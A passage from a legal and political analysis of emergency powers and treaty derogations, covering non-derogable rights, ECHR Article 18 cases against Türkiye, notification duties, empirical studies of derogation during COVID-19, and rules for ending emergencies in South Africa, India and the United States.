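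The European Court of Human Rights considered the derogation only for the rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association. It found that Yalçınkaya had no proper chance to challenge the data from the ByLock app, and that the Turkish courts had used his membership of a lawful trade union against him. The government hadn't explained why the emergency required either of these. According to the Court's press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023), about 8,500 similar applications were pending, and the authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users.

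Six judges dissented on Article 7 and saw the problem as one of evidence, which falls under the right to a fair trial. A state can derogate from that right but not from Article 7, so on the dissenters' view, a government with better reasons than Türkiye's might have been able to defend such convictions.

### Rights that no emergency can suspend

Each of the three main treaties with a derogation clause has its own list of non-derogable rights. The American Convention's is much the longest.

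| Right | ICCPR | ECHR | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes, and from forced labour |
| No punishment without law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freedom of conscience and religion | Yes | No | Yes |
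| No prison for failing to fulfil a contract | Yes | No | No |
| No second trial for the same offence | No | Yes, for states that joined Protocol No. 7 | No |
| Family, name, nationality and children's rights | No | No | Yes |
| Participation in government, including voting | No | No | Yes |
| Court guarantees essential to protect the listed rights | Not in the text | Not in the text | Yes |
| Speech, assembly and association | No | No | No |

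Separate protocols to the ICCPR and the ECHR also make abolition of the death penalty non-derogable for states that have joined them.

According to the Human Rights Committee, the ICCPR lists some rights as ones that governments may never suspend because they are peremptory norms, which are rules of international law that no state may set aside. Freedom from torture is one example. It lists others, such as the right not to be jailed for being unable to fulfil a contract, because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. The list therefore doesn't rank rights by importance, and a government may not suspend a right at will just because it isn't listed.

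### What the Human Rights Committee has added

In General Comment 29, the Committee identified further protections that a state cannot suspend. The most important for preventing abuse concern the courts:

- Detainees must still be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether their detention is lawful.
- Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and the presumption of innocence still applies.
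- People whose rights the state has violated must have an effective remedy, although the state may adjust the procedure for obtaining one.
- A trial that could end in a death sentence must meet every fair-trial requirement in the treaty.

It also ruled out taking hostages, secret detention and collective punishment, and required humane treatment of all detainees.

Article 4's list names none of these protections, so a government could object that the Committee is rewriting a treaty that states negotiated word by word. Two of the Committee's arguments answer this fairly well. The first is that non-derogable rights are worth little if nobody can enforce them, since a prisoner is easy to torture when no court can intervene. The second is that the law of armed conflict guarantees parts of a fair trial even during war, so it would be strange if a government could deny them in a lesser crisis.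 This second argument is the more persuasive for the basic elements of a fair trial, but it doesn't support every procedural rule that applies in normal times.

The protection for detainees doesn't necessarily conflict with *Brannigan and McBride*. Britain had suspended the duty to bring every suspect before a judge automatically, but detainees could still start a case themselves, which is the right the Committee's rule protects. The Indian Supreme Court's 1976 decision that detainees couldn't challenge unlawful detention during the emergency would have violated this rule, although India didn't join the ICCPR until 1979.

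An automatic hearing is a better safeguard than a right to file a case, because a prisoner without a lawyer may never manage to file one. A drafter should require both, with a short fixed deadline for the hearing.

### Whether the lists prevent entrenchment

The lists mostly protect people from the worst physical abuse and do much less to protect political competition. Under the ICCPR and the ECHR, a government can derogate from the rights to vote, protest, publish and form parties, and Germany, India and Türkiye all restricted several of these rights.

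There are reasons to leave political rights derogable. Ukraine didn't hold the presidential election due in March 2024 because it was under martial law and Russia was attacking its cities. An earthquake or epidemic can also make voting unsafe for a while. If the treaties banned every postponement, governments with honest reasons to delay a vote would have to break them. A court must instead decide whether a particular postponement was strictly necessary, and for how long.

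The American Convention takes the stricter approach of making participation in government non-derogable, including the right to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections. But it lets states derogate from the rights to speech, assembly and association, so a ruler could hold an election on time while the opposition can't campaign. Three of the four rulers in the case histories kept to the election date or brought it forward, so protecting the vote alone leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

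El Salvador, a party to the American Convention, illustrates another gap. Bukele's party amended the constitution so that he could run indefinitely, without suspending the right to vote, and a permanent amendment isn't a derogation. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention, had advised in 2021 that indefinite presidential re-election is incompatible with representative democracy. Opponents can use that opinion to challenge the amendment legally, but their argument doesn't depend on the emergency.

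The ban on retroactive punishment has similar limits. It protects opponents from new crimes written to cover their past conduct, and Yalçınkaya benefited from the related rule against stretching the definition of an existing crime. But it protects only the accused. A rule of this kind would not have stopped India's parliament from retroactively rewriting the election offences to save Indira Gandhi's seat, because the change was in her favour.

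Article 5(2) of the ICCPR forbids states from restricting rights under another treaty on the pretext that the ICCPR protects them less. El Salvador therefore can't use the ICCPR's shorter list of rights that can't be suspended to justify suspending voting rights that the American Convention protects.

### Rules against hidden purposes

Article 18 of the ECHR addresses entrenchment more directly by forbidding governments to use permitted restrictions on rights for any purpose the treaty doesn't allow. For example, a government may detain a suspect to investigate a crime, but not to keep a rival off the ballot.

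Governments often have more than one motive. Since *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the Strasbourg Court has asked whether an improper purpose was predominant. It can infer the answer from context, including the timing of an arrest, official statements and the weakness of the evidence.

Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman and civil society leader, had been in detention since October 2017 over protests in 2013 and the coup attempt. The Court ruled in 2019 that the authorities had no reasonable suspicion against him and wanted to silence him. Prosecutors had indicted him more than five years after the protests, and only months after President Erdoğan publicly attacked him. Law and Pluralism's *Kavala v. Turkey* describes the authorities' aim as silencing activists and human rights defenders.

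*Selahattin Demirtaş v. Turkey (No. 2)* (2020) comes closest to a judgment about entrenchment. Demirtaş was a leader of the main pro-Kurdish party and a member of parliament. He was detained from November 2016, through the April 2017 referendum on presidential powers and the June 2018 presidential election, in which he had to run from prison. Despite Türkiye's derogation, the Grand Chamber found that the predominant purpose of his detention was to stifle pluralism and limit political debate, and that it violated the right to free elections because he couldn't take part in parliament's work.

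The European Court of Human Rights doesn't always examine whether a government had an ulterior purpose under Article 18. In Mehmet Hasan Altan's case, it considered a separate ruling on Article 18 unnecessary because it had already found his detention unlawful. In his brother's case, *Ahmet Hüsrev Altan v. Turkey* (2021), it examined the complaint and held that the evidence did not establish an ulterior purpose, though it still found the detention unlawful and not strictly required by the emergency. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat the absence of an Article 18 violation as evidence that a government acted honestly.

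A court may be wise to avoid ruling on a government's motive where it can, because motive is difficult to prove and a government is more likely to accept that it made a legal error than that it jailed someone in bad faith. But if judges find only a series of separate errors in detention orders, they may never say that the errors all helped the same leader. Even an explicit finding of bad faith does not by itself free the prisoner, and Türkiye kept both Kavala and Demirtaş in prison after the judgments in their cases.

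The ICCPR has no close equivalent to Article 18. Under its Article 5(1), nothing in the treaty gives a state a right to act with the aim of destroying the rights in it, or of limiting them more than the treaty allows. The Human Rights Committee mentions this rule alongside Article 4 as a protection against the abuse of emergency powers. The rule would block the argument that a valid derogation lets a ruler abolish competitive elections. For smaller abuses, such as closing one newspaper before a vote, the strict necessity test is probably more useful because a reviewer can apply it without proving the ruler's aim.

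### Limits to write into national law

National constitutions can forbid more than the treaties do. Portugal's bars any constitutional revision during a state of emergency, and Spain's bars starting a revision during one. If courts had enforced a similar rule, it would have stopped India's amendments in 1975, Türkiye's new presidential system in 2017 and El Salvador's removal of term limits in 2025. A ruler could get around the rule by ending the emergency first, but would then lose the powers that kept opponents in jail or off the streets. The ban should also cover electoral laws and the rules for appointing judges, since El Salvador's assembly changed the number of seats and municipalities through ordinary legislation.

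Elections need a narrower exception. The law could let parliament postpone an election only where voting is physically unsafe, and only for a short fixed period, with a court reviewing each postponement. Parliament should keep sitting in the meantime, and detained members should be able to attend or vote remotely unless a court has approved their detention on evidence of a specific crime.

Officials should also have to give written reasons for each measure, as well as for the declaration. Türkiye lost on several points in *Aksoy* and *Yalçınkaya* partly because it offered no detailed reasons. Requiring a government to write down its reasons at the time would make it harder to invent them later and would give a detainee's lawyer something specific to challenge.

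## Notifying and supervising a derogation

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) traces the duty to notify other governments of a derogation to the treaty drafters' doubts about national institutions. Parliaments could authorise abuses, and courts often deferred to the government.

A good notice also helps people at home check whether their government keeps to its terms. Suppose a government facing violent demonstrations in one region gives notice that it is suspending freedom of assembly and association there for twelve months. As Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out, voters and campaign groups can then see whether it suspends any other right, extends the suspension to other regions or continues it beyond twelve months.

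### What the notice must contain

| Treaty | Recipient | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | The other parties, through the UN Secretary-General | The provisions suspended and the reasons | Immediately, and again when the derogation ends |
| ECHR | The Secretary General of the Council of Europe | The measures taken and the reasons | No deadline in the text; again when the measures end |
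| American Convention | The other parties, through the Secretary General of the Organization of American States | The provisions suspended, the reasons and the planned end date | Immediately |

Only the American Convention requires the notice to give an end date. The ICCPR's text doesn't require states to describe their measures. But the Human Rights Committee had received many notices that were little more than summaries, so General Comment 29 calls for full information about the measures, a clear explanation of the reasons for them and copies of the relevant laws. A state must notify again if it extends the emergency or takes further measures.

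Guatemala filed the first derogation notice of the COVID-19 pandemic on 10 March 2020. According to Comstock (2026), *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, the country's ambassador told the UN that Guatemala had declared an emergency and planned to restrict movement, assembly and demonstrations. The notice cited the World Health Organization's declaration of an international health emergency.

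Other notices are much less useful. Comstock reports that some states send several pages on the type of emergency, the places affected and the expected duration, while others send a sentence or two. The final report (2025) of the International Law Association's committee on emergencies cites a count in which only 15 of 22 states that derogated from the ICCPR over the pandemic described their measures. The committee doesn't accept the excuse that a government can't be precise at the start of an unfamiliar crisis when the emergency is a coup or terrorism, which states have dealt with many times before.

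### Late and missing notices

The Strasbourg institutions expect notice without avoidable delay. In *Lawless*, Ireland wrote to the Secretary General twelve days after its detention power took effect, enclosing the proclamation and the law, and the Court considered this prompt enough. In *Greece v. the United Kingdom*, the 1950s case about British emergency measures in Cyprus, the European Commission of Human Rights found a three-month delay too long. The Greek colonels later took more than four months to send their reasons.

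A late notice doesn't necessarily invalidate a derogation, and the Commission didn't treat Britain's as void. Lawless also complained that Ireland had waited months before publishing its notice at home. The Court answered that the Convention doesn't require a state to do so. This is a gap in the rules, because a detainee's lawyer can't use a notice that only diplomats have seen.

The consequences of sending no notice at all are less clear. The International Law Association concludes that a state that doesn't notify can't claim the right to derogate and remains fully bound by the treaty. In *Zambrano Vélez v. Ecuador* (2007), the Inter-American Court treated failure to notify as a separate breach.

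The Human Rights Committee was more lenient in *Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay* (1981). Uruguay's military government had barred people who had stood for certain left-wing parties from political activity for fifteen years. In its notice, the government gave almost no detail about the emergency, saying that everyone knew about it. The Committee accepted that the right to derogate might not depend on a formal notice, but held that a state must still give a sufficiently detailed account of the facts. Uruguay hadn't explained why restoring peace and order required a fifteen-year ban, so the Committee ruled against it.

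A government may lose little by not giving notice of a derogation. The International Law Association notes that human rights bodies consider an emergency when judging whether a restriction was proportionate, even if the state hasn't derogated. This helps a government that has banned gatherings much more than one that has detained people, because the ECHR's right to liberty has no limitation clause.

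### Who can respond

The UN Secretary-General circulates each notice but doesn't approve or reject it. Other states may object, and some of the drafters apparently expected states to police each other. According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, formal disputes between states over derogations have been rare, and all have been in Europe.

The European disputes show that complaints by one state against another can work when governments are willing to accept the political consequences. Five European states brought a case against Türkiye in 1982, after a military coup there. They settled in 1985, when Türkiye undertook to lift martial law within eighteen months. Governments seldom bring such cases for people who aren't their own citizens, because doing so damages relations with the other state and brings them little in return.

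The Human Rights Committee can examine a derogation through its usual reviews and complaints, but a state's periodic reports are years apart. The Committee has occasionally asked a government for an urgent special report on the human rights situation in its country.

The Strasbourg Court can give a binding judgment, but only after someone brings a case, usually once the national courts have finished with it. The delays are long even in the leading cases:

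| Case | Events | Judgment | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lawless* | 1957 | 1961 | 4 years |
| *Brannigan and McBride* | 1989 | 1993 | 4 years |
| *Aksoy* | 1992 | 1996 | 4 years |
| *A. and Others* | From 2001 | 2009 | 7 years |
| *Dareskizb* | 2008 | 2021 | 13 years |
| *Mehmet Hasan Altan* | 2016 | 2018 | 18 months |
| *Yüksel Yalçınkaya* | 2016 | 2023 | 7 years |

The Court decided Altan's case quickly because it gave the case priority, but Turkish voters had already approved the new presidential system eleven months before the judgment. An international court that takes several years can compensate a victim and clarify the law for the next emergency, but it can't stop a ruler who needs to win only one election or referendum. National courts can be faster. The House of Lords ruled against Britain's detention of foreign suspects three years after it began, more than four years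 before the Strasbourg court did.

### When a state ignores a judgment

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, supervises how states carry out the Strasbourg Court's judgments. It reviews what each state has done and can adopt resolutions demanding more. Since 2010, if a state refuses to comply, the Committee has been able to send the case back to the Court by a two-thirds majority.

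The Committee of Ministers has rarely used this procedure, but it did so in Osman Kavala's case. In December 2019 the Court told Türkiye to release him immediately. In February 2020 a Turkish court acquitted him of charges over the 2013 protests, but the authorities detained him again the same day over the coup attempt. The Committee repeatedly called for his release, and in February 2022 it referred the case back to the Court.

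That April, an Istanbul court convicted Kavala of attempting to overthrow the government and sentenced him to life in prison without parole. In July 2022 the Grand Chamber ruled, by sixteen votes to one, that Türkiye had failed to carry out the first judgment. Türkiye's highest appeal court upheld the life sentence in September 2023, and Kavala stayed in prison.

The procedure had worked better in its first use. Azerbaijan released Ilgar Mammadov, an opposition politician, in 2018, eight months after the Committee of Ministers referred his case, and its supreme court acquitted him in 2020. Türkiye has also complied with some judgments about the emergency. Mehmet Hasan Altan left prison about three months after the judgment in his case. Governments seem more likely to comply when the prisoner matters less to them.

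After a second judgment, the main sanction left is to suspend or expel the state from the Council of Europe. The organisation expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. Expulsion would also deprive everyone in the country, including the other political prisoners, of the right to bring new cases to Strasbourg. Other governments are therefore reluctant to expel a state, and a ruler who knows this can ignore a few judgments while complying with most of the rest.

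### Which states derogate

Governments derogate even though international bodies can do so little. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that they do it mainly for a domestic audience. A government that expects trouble from voters and judges can use a notice to show that its restrictions are lawful and temporary, which gains it some time, while a dictator who controls the courts has no need for one.

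To test this, they collected every derogation notice they could find under the ICCPR, the ECHR and the American Convention up to 2008. They counted 586 derogations by 33 states. Peru made 264 of them, since its constitution limits each emergency to sixty days and it therefore has to file frequent renewals.

To find out which governments could have derogated and didn't, their coders also read the US State Department's annual human rights reports for signs of an emergency, declared or undeclared. They counted each year of emergency in each country separately and found 1,193 cases from 1977 to 2007 among countries that had joined at least one of the treaties. Only about 20% of the eligible states derogated.

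The researchers then estimated how a country's institutions affected the odds of a derogation, adjusting for political violence, income, population, foreign aid, trade and the time since the last derogation. In the full model, being a stable democracy multiplied the odds by about 2.5, and having a court with power to review the executive roughly doubled them. The combination mattered most, since stable democracies without such a court were no more likely to derogate than countries that had neither.

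Stable democracies were also more likely to specify which rights they were suspending and for how long. This fits the theory well, since a government trying to reassure voters has to give them some details. The researchers found no sign that aid from the United States or the European Union, or trade with them, affected the decision.

Long derogations are harder for the theory to explain. If voters and judges lose patience with a permanent emergency, a democracy shouldn't keep renewing its derogation for years. But Britain derogated over Northern Ireland from 1976 to 1984 and again from 1988 to 2001, and Israel has had a derogation in force since 1991. When the Strasbourg Court upheld seven days' detention in *Marshall* in 2001, Britain was relying on a notice it had filed about nine years before the arrest.

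Hafner-Burton and colleagues reply that long derogations by such countries coincide with severe political violence, and that several targeted foreigners or remote regions, so most voters felt little effect. This is plausible, but it is also a serious weakness in the safeguard, because restraint that depends on voters fails to protect the people with the fewest votes.

Türkiye's derogation for its south-eastern provinces shows that a derogation notice can suggest better conduct than actually occurs. Türkiye lifted restrictions in some provinces in 1991 and in May 1992 withdrew the derogation for every right except liberty. The researchers count both steps as support for the theory. About six months after the partial withdrawal, police in the region detained and tortured Zeki Aksoy.

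This study classes Türkiye and Venezuela as stable democracies with strong courts for part of the period. Its measure of court strength records only whether a court has the formal power to review the executive, not whether judges dare to use it. Governments also choose whether to notify, so the results can't show that notifying made them behave better.

### Whether abuse increases during a derogation

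*Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) compares human rights violations during notified ICCPR derogations with violations at other times, using a worldwide sample from 1981 to 2008. A government may lawfully restrict assembly more during a derogation, but torture should be no more common than before, because the ban on it is non-derogable. If torture increases, the treaty isn't restraining the government enough.

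| Type of government | Change during derogations |
|---|---|
| Autocracies | More violations of both derogable and non-derogable rights |
| Anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features | More violations of some rights of each kind |
| Democracies | No statistically significant change |

Neumayer concludes that the ICCPR fails to protect non-derogable rights where people most need the protection. The violence that leads a government to derogate may also lead its police to torture more people, whether or not it files a notice, so the derogation itself may not have caused the increase. Even so, the treaty was supposed to protect these rights during such violence, and in autocracies it didn't.

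The result for democracies is somewhat reassuring, but a change too small or irregular for the statistics to detect could still have been serious for the people affected.

### Derogations during the pandemic

COVID-19 made comparison easier because nearly every government faced the same kind of crisis at once. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) followed 139 countries for 69 weeks, from March 2020 to June 2021. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 states derogated from the ICCPR. They filed 92 derogations, which lasted 41 days on average. Guatemala and Peru accounted for 35 of the 92.

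The researchers combined these notices with weekly records of public health restrictions and quarterly expert ratings of abuses. They adjusted for COVID-19 cases and deaths, earlier derogations, the rule of law, civil liberties and the strength of civil society. They then estimated how a typical country would behave with and without a derogation.

Derogating states restricted people more. By June 2021 they had a 54% chance of limiting movement inside the country, against 18% for the others. On abuses, the results were mixed:

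| Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Measures with proper time limits | 86–89% likely with a derogation, about 66% without |
| No discriminatory measures | 4–5 percentage points more likely with a derogation, but the gap had disappeared by June 2021 |
| Violations of non-derogable rights | No measurable difference |

The result on time limits is strong, but the one on discrimination is weak because the model estimated only an 82% probability that derogating states did better at all. The abstract of *Pandemic Pass?* also says that derogating states respected non-derogable rights while states that didn't derogate were more likely to violate them, but the estimates don't support that contrast. The paper even discusses signs that derogating states enforced their rules more abusively, and suggests that police officers know little about treaties and have no particular reason to care about them.

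None of this shows that derogating improves behaviour, as Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge. States that notify may already be the more careful ones. A government with good lawyers will probably both put an end date in its lockdown order and notify the UN, so the notice and the time limit would go together even if the notice had no effect. National law could produce the same pattern. Peru's sixty-day limit forces the government to set an end date, and each renewal gives it a reason to send another notice.

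Adjusting for the rule of law reduces this problem, but a country's overall rule-of-law score doesn't measure how careful its lawyers were at a given time. A better test would compare governments required by national law to notify with similar governments that could choose whether to. Few national laws require notification, so there is little to compare.

Comstock analysed more than 70,000 daily observations of countries from January 2020 to February 2021. States were more likely to derogate as global deaths rose and as the World Health Organization issued more statements, but the severity of their own outbreaks generally made no significant difference. A derogation notice during the pandemic was therefore poor evidence that the country sending it faced an unusually grave emergency.

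### States where democracy was already weakening

The same three researchers separately studied democratic backsliding, in which leaders deliberately weaken the checks on their own power. In *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), they used a 0 to 1 index of how far each government's pandemic response violated democratic standards, and treated scores above 0.3 as high risk.

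The odds of derogating were about 3.8 times as high for high-risk states as for other states, though this estimate has considerable uncertainty. The pattern was nearly the opposite before 2008, when stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to derogate.

Among the high-risk states, those that derogated did better in some ways. Their estimated chance of having no discriminatory measures was close to 100%, compared with 45–53% for those that didn't derogate. The states that derogated were also less likely to commit serious abuses when enforcing their rules, and probably more likely to set time limits. The estimates were too uncertain to show whether the two groups differed on non-derogable rights.

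Media restrictions showed the opposite pattern. High-risk states that derogated had a 96–100% chance of imposing major ones, compared with 87–92% for those that didn't. This may be the study's most important finding for anyone worried about entrenchment, because a ruler who wants to stay in office gains more from silencing journalists than from a discriminatory lockdown.

The evidence for these estimates is thin. All the high-risk states that derogated were in Central or South America, so something else those countries had in common could explain the results. The backsliding index is also partly built from the same kinds of abuse it is used to explain, so states with high scores would be expected to show more abuse.

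El Salvador shows that a good record of notification can reveal little about a government's conduct. It filed five of the 92 pandemic derogations. In May 2021, within the study period, Bukele's party removed the judges of the constitutional chamber, a step that required no derogation.

### Proposals for reform

Helfer (2021), in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*, starts from the fact that many more states adopt emergency measures than formally derogate. By early May 2020, half the parties to the American Convention had derogated over the pandemic, but only 21% of the parties to the ECHR and 8% of the parties to the ICCPR. He proposes reforms in five areas:

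- Embeddedness, or building derogation into national law. A Dominican law of 2018 is a rare example of an emergency statute that requires the government to derogate, and Armenia's was the only constitution to mention derogations.
- Engagement between supervisory bodies and states before a complaint arrives. The Human Rights Committee could use its urgent requests for special reports to review derogations.
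- Information, since many notices are too vague for anyone to check.
- Timing, which includes when derogations end and how quickly international bodies can respond to them.
- Scope, including the unsettled boundary between derogations and ordinary limitations.

In 2018, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments, recommended that the Secretary General open an inquiry whenever a state derogates and then discuss the answers with the government. This would be much faster than a court case. But an appointed official would be questioning the governments that fund the organisation, so the inquiries would have to be automatic to be credible.

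By 2026 little of this had become binding law. States hadn't amended the derogation articles of the ICCPR or the ECHR. In April 2020 the Human Rights Committee reminded states of their existing duty to notify pandemic derogations immediately. In its 2025 report, the International Law Association still warned that vague notices can weaken protection and that notification achieves little if supervisory bodies treat it as a "mere bureaucratic exercise".

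Embeddedness looks the most promising of the five because a country can adopt it without waiting for anyone else. A national emergency statute could require the government to notify within seven days, attach every order, list the rights affected and publish the notice at home the same day. It could also provide that any measure missing from the notice lapses. A detainee's lawyer could then rely on a defective notice in a local court within weeks, instead of raising it in Strasbourg years later.

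## Ending an emergency

The two treaties differ on whether an emergency has to end. In General Comment 29, the Human Rights Committee requires derogating measures to be exceptional and temporary, and says a derogating state's main aim must be to return to normality. The Strasbourg Court has never expressly required an emergency to be temporary. In *A. and Others*, which concerned Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects, it noted that the emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. It also rejected the argument that the British measures were invalid because they were not temporary, since Parliament reviewed them annually.

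In *Marshall*, a 2001 case about detention in Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights considered remarks by the Human Rights Committee, which had called Britain's emergency powers there "excessive" and suggested that Britain consider withdrawing its derogation. According to the Court's guide, the Court saw nothing in those remarks to show that keeping the derogation breached the ICCPR.

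In *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, Wallace (2020) calculated that the average ECHR derogation had lasted 1,437 days, or about four years, counting from the first emergency measures. A few very long derogations raise that average, such as Britain's first over Northern Ireland, which lasted 11,025 days, or more than thirty years. But Wallace is right that the Court has shown little concern about these long derogations.

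Requiring governments to keep checking whether they still need emergency powers is more useful than requiring every emergency to be temporary. Wars and insurgencies sometimes last for years, and nobody can say in advance how long is too long.

### The duty of continuing review

In *Brannigan and McBride*, the Strasbourg Court found that the ECHR already requires permanent review of the need for emergency measures. It derived this requirement from the duty to notify and from proportionality. Because the strict necessity test becomes harder to meet as a crisis fades, the Court also considers whether a government has relaxed its measures over time.

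In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Hakan Baş, a judge detained after the 2016 coup attempt. He had gone about fourteen months without appearing in person before a court reviewing his detention. The Court accepted that a state may need time to restore all the usual safeguards, but it found this delay too long even in an emergency.

Wallace proposes a new protocol to the ECHR that would require states to set up national review procedures and put sunset clauses in their emergency measures. A review should cover each measure separately. If parliament can only vote on the whole emergency, members who want to keep border checks must also vote to keep detention without trial.

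### What happens if nobody acts

Emergency laws differ most in what happens when parliament is divided, distracted or afraid to vote.

| Way of ending | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The emergency ends | The crisis may outlast the date |
| Renewal by vote | The emergency ends | A loyal majority can renew it indefinitely |
| Termination by the legislature | The emergency continues | Opponents must assemble a majority, or more |
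| Court review | The emergency continues | Someone must sue, and judges often defer |

A drafter can combine all four, and section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution comes close to doing so. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60%. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote. Any competent court may rule on whether the declaration, an extension or a measure taken under it is valid, and a court must review each detention without trial within ten days.

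In South Africa's 400-seat National Assembly, the first extension of a state of emergency needs 201 votes, and each later extension needs 240. The African National Congress held more than 240 seats until 2019, so for over two decades it could have passed later extensions without any opposition votes.

Like the governments of Estonia and Chile, South Africa's government had an easier alternative to declaring a state of emergency, which section 37 of its constitution governs. During the COVID-19 pandemic it declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 statute instead. That statute lets a minister extend the state of disaster by a month at a time without parliament's approval, and ministers kept it in force from March 2020 to April 2022.

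### What India changed after 1977

India was already under an emergency when Indira Gandhi declared another in June 1975. The government had proclaimed the earlier one in December 1971 for a war with Pakistan that lasted two weeks, and didn't revoke it until March 1977. The constitution set no expiry date for a proclamation once parliament had approved it.

The 44th Amendment (1978) made several changes:

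- The cabinet must advise the president in writing to proclaim an emergency. Gandhi had told her cabinet afterwards.
- "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground.
- Both houses must approve the proclamation within a month, and renew it every six months. Each vote requires a majority of all members and two-thirds of those voting.
- The lower house can end the emergency at any time by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting within fourteen days to vote on doing so.
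- The government can no longer suspend the right to go to court to protect life and personal liberty.

The two-thirds rule would not have stopped Gandhi, although it looks like the most important of these. Amending India's constitution required the same majority in each house, and her government obtained it repeatedly during the emergency, while many of her opponents were in jail. The narrower grounds would have been a greater obstacle, since nobody could plausibly describe the strikes and protests of 1975 as an armed rebellion. The right to go to court would have helped the detainees most directly.

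### Ackerman's rising thresholds

Ackerman's proposal for a short emergency regime after terrorist attacks raises the majority needed for renewal, to try to stop legislators loyal to the executive from extending the emergency indefinitely. After the first week or two, the legislature would have to approve the emergency by a simple majority. Each vote would authorise about two more months, and the required majority would rise to 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every later extension.

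In a 100-seat legislature, the numbers are:

| Vote | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 50 |
| First extension | 60 | 41 |
| Second extension | 70 | 31 |
| Every later extension | 80 | 21 |

Suppose the governing party has 58 seats. It can approve the emergency alone, but it needs two opposition votes after about two months, 12 after about four, and 22 after about six. The government therefore has to give opposition members reasons they can accept, and perhaps drop the measures they object to most.

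One objection is that 21 members could end emergency powers that the country still needed, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ukraine's parliament has 450 seats, some of them vacant, and several extensions of martial law during the Russian invasion have passed with roughly 320 to 350 votes. An 80% threshold would require 360. Ackerman can answer that he designed the scheme for terrorism, not wars of survival. A drafter who wants to use it more widely should add an exception for invasion, defined narrowly enough that a government can't apply it to a protest movement.

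Requiring a larger majority for each renewal also fails when a ruler controls nearly all the seats in the legislature. El Salvador's 57-to-3 renewal vote in September 2026 would have met the threshold at every stage of Ackerman's scheme.

Whatever the threshold, the law should set it as a share of all seats rather than of members present. If the government jails 30 opposition members of a 100-seat legislature, an 80% threshold requires only 56 votes from the 70 members who remain. If the threshold is a share of all seats, the government needs 80 votes, so it would have to release some of its opponents and persuade them.

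### Why frequent renewals may do little

Requiring a vote every month instead of every six months adds little protection if each vote is almost certain to pass. If each renewal passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that an emergency survives *n* renewals is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each renewal passes | Chance of surviving 24 monthly renewals |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62 |
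| 0.80 | 0.80²⁴ ≈ 0.005 |

In this illustration, which is not an estimate for any country, two years of monthly votes would probably fail to end an emergency in a docile legislature but would almost certainly end one in a legislature that had real doubts at each vote.

Real votes aren't independent, because mostly the same people vote each month. This usually makes renewal requirements even weaker. For example, suppose there is an even chance that a legislature is loyal and always renews, and an even chance that it renews each time with probability 0.96. The chance that the first renewal passes is still 0.98, but the chance that all 24 pass rises from 0.62 to about 0.69.

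A drafter should therefore try to make each vote less predictable, not just more frequent. Publishing the government's evidence before the vote, requiring a debate and raising the voting threshold could all help. An election could help more by changing who votes, as long as the opposition can campaign.

### How Congress lost its power to end an emergency

Under the sunset clause in the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for decades.

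The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in immigration law, which one house had used to overrule an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985, Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

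Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each house to override a veto. If all members vote, a president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. In 2023 Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency through a resolution that President Biden signed.

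The disputes over Trump's tariffs in 2025 and 2026 also showed that the House can delay a vote on ending an emergency by changing its own rules. The act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, and it sets deadlines for a vote once a member introduces a resolution. As the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* describes, the House got around these deadlines by declaring that long stretches of the calendar didn't count as days for this purpose. According to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026), the last of these rules stalled a vote on the Canadian emergency until 31 January 2026.

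The Senate had meanwhile voted to end three of Trump's emergencies, concerning Canada, the trade deficit and Brazil, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office to the Speaker of the House. Once its rule expired, the House passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), a one-sentence resolution ending the Canadian emergency, on 11 February. The vote was 219 to 211, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. That was 68 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Senate could pass the resolution by a simple majority, but the Council on Foreign Relations expected Trump to veto it (*The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, 2026).

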